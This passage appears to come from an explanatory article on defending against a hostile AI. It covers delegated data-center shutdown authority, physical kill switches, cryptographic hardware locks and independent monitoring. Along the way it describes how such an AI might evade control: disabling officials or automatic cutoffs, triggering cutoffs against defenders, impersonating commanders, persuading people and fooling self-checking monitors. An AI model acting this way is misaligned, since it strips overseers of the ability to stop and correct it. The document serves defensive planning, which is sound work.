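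His plan for a hostile AI requires officials to authorize each serious step, so it depends on leaders when the AI has most to gain by removing them. Delegating this authority in advance would help. Suppose three teams in different cities are authorized to order a data center to shut down, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of disabling each team, independently of the others. The chance that the order can still be given is 87.5 percent if any one team can give it, but 50 percent if two must agree.

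Giving each team this power makes mistakes more likely. If each has a 1 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of wrongly ordering a shutdown, at least one will do so in about 3 percent of years. Requiring two teams to agree cuts this to about 0.03 percent if their errors are independent. A mistaken shutdown of one data center costs money, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, so governments can delegate data center shutdowns much more freely. Shutting down a national power grid would also kill people, so it would make sense to let many people order small, reversible measures and to keep stricter rules for drastic ones.

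Automatic cutoffs don't need a living leader, but an AI might disable them or set them off deliberately, perhaps to shut down systems that people were using to defend themselves. Gruetzemacher therefore favors physical controls, such as hand-operated emergency switches for power plants and hardware that keeps autonomous machines from acting without a valid cryptographic code. He builds on work by Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, another RAND researcher, who want to block an AI's more reliable methods of attack so that it has to depend on riskier ones, such as persuading people.

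Stocks of food, medicine and backup power would also make shutdowns less harmful. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will act sooner if they expect the damage to be manageable. This would matter most for an inexperienced successor, who might otherwise hesitate for hours before cutting off electricity to a city.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. These rules are meant to stop ambitious people, but they would also limit what a hostile AI could do by capturing or impersonating one commander. Buying from several suppliers also makes it less likely that every system will fail at once, unless they are all built on the same model.

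AI companies could apply that principle to their own monitoring. OpenAI concluded after the July incident that companies need several overlapping, independent controls. A company that used a competitor's model to check its own agents, and kept records on machines the agents couldn't reach, would be harder to fool than one whose models checked themselves.

The people who run these controls need successors too. A company could give shutdown authority to deputies in other cities and make sure they know whom to call in the government, at the cloud providers and at rival companies. The deputies should also practice without their superiors. In one useful drill, an alarm like the one on June 27 would go off, the head of security would be unreachable, and a convincing message in his voice would tell everyone to carry on.
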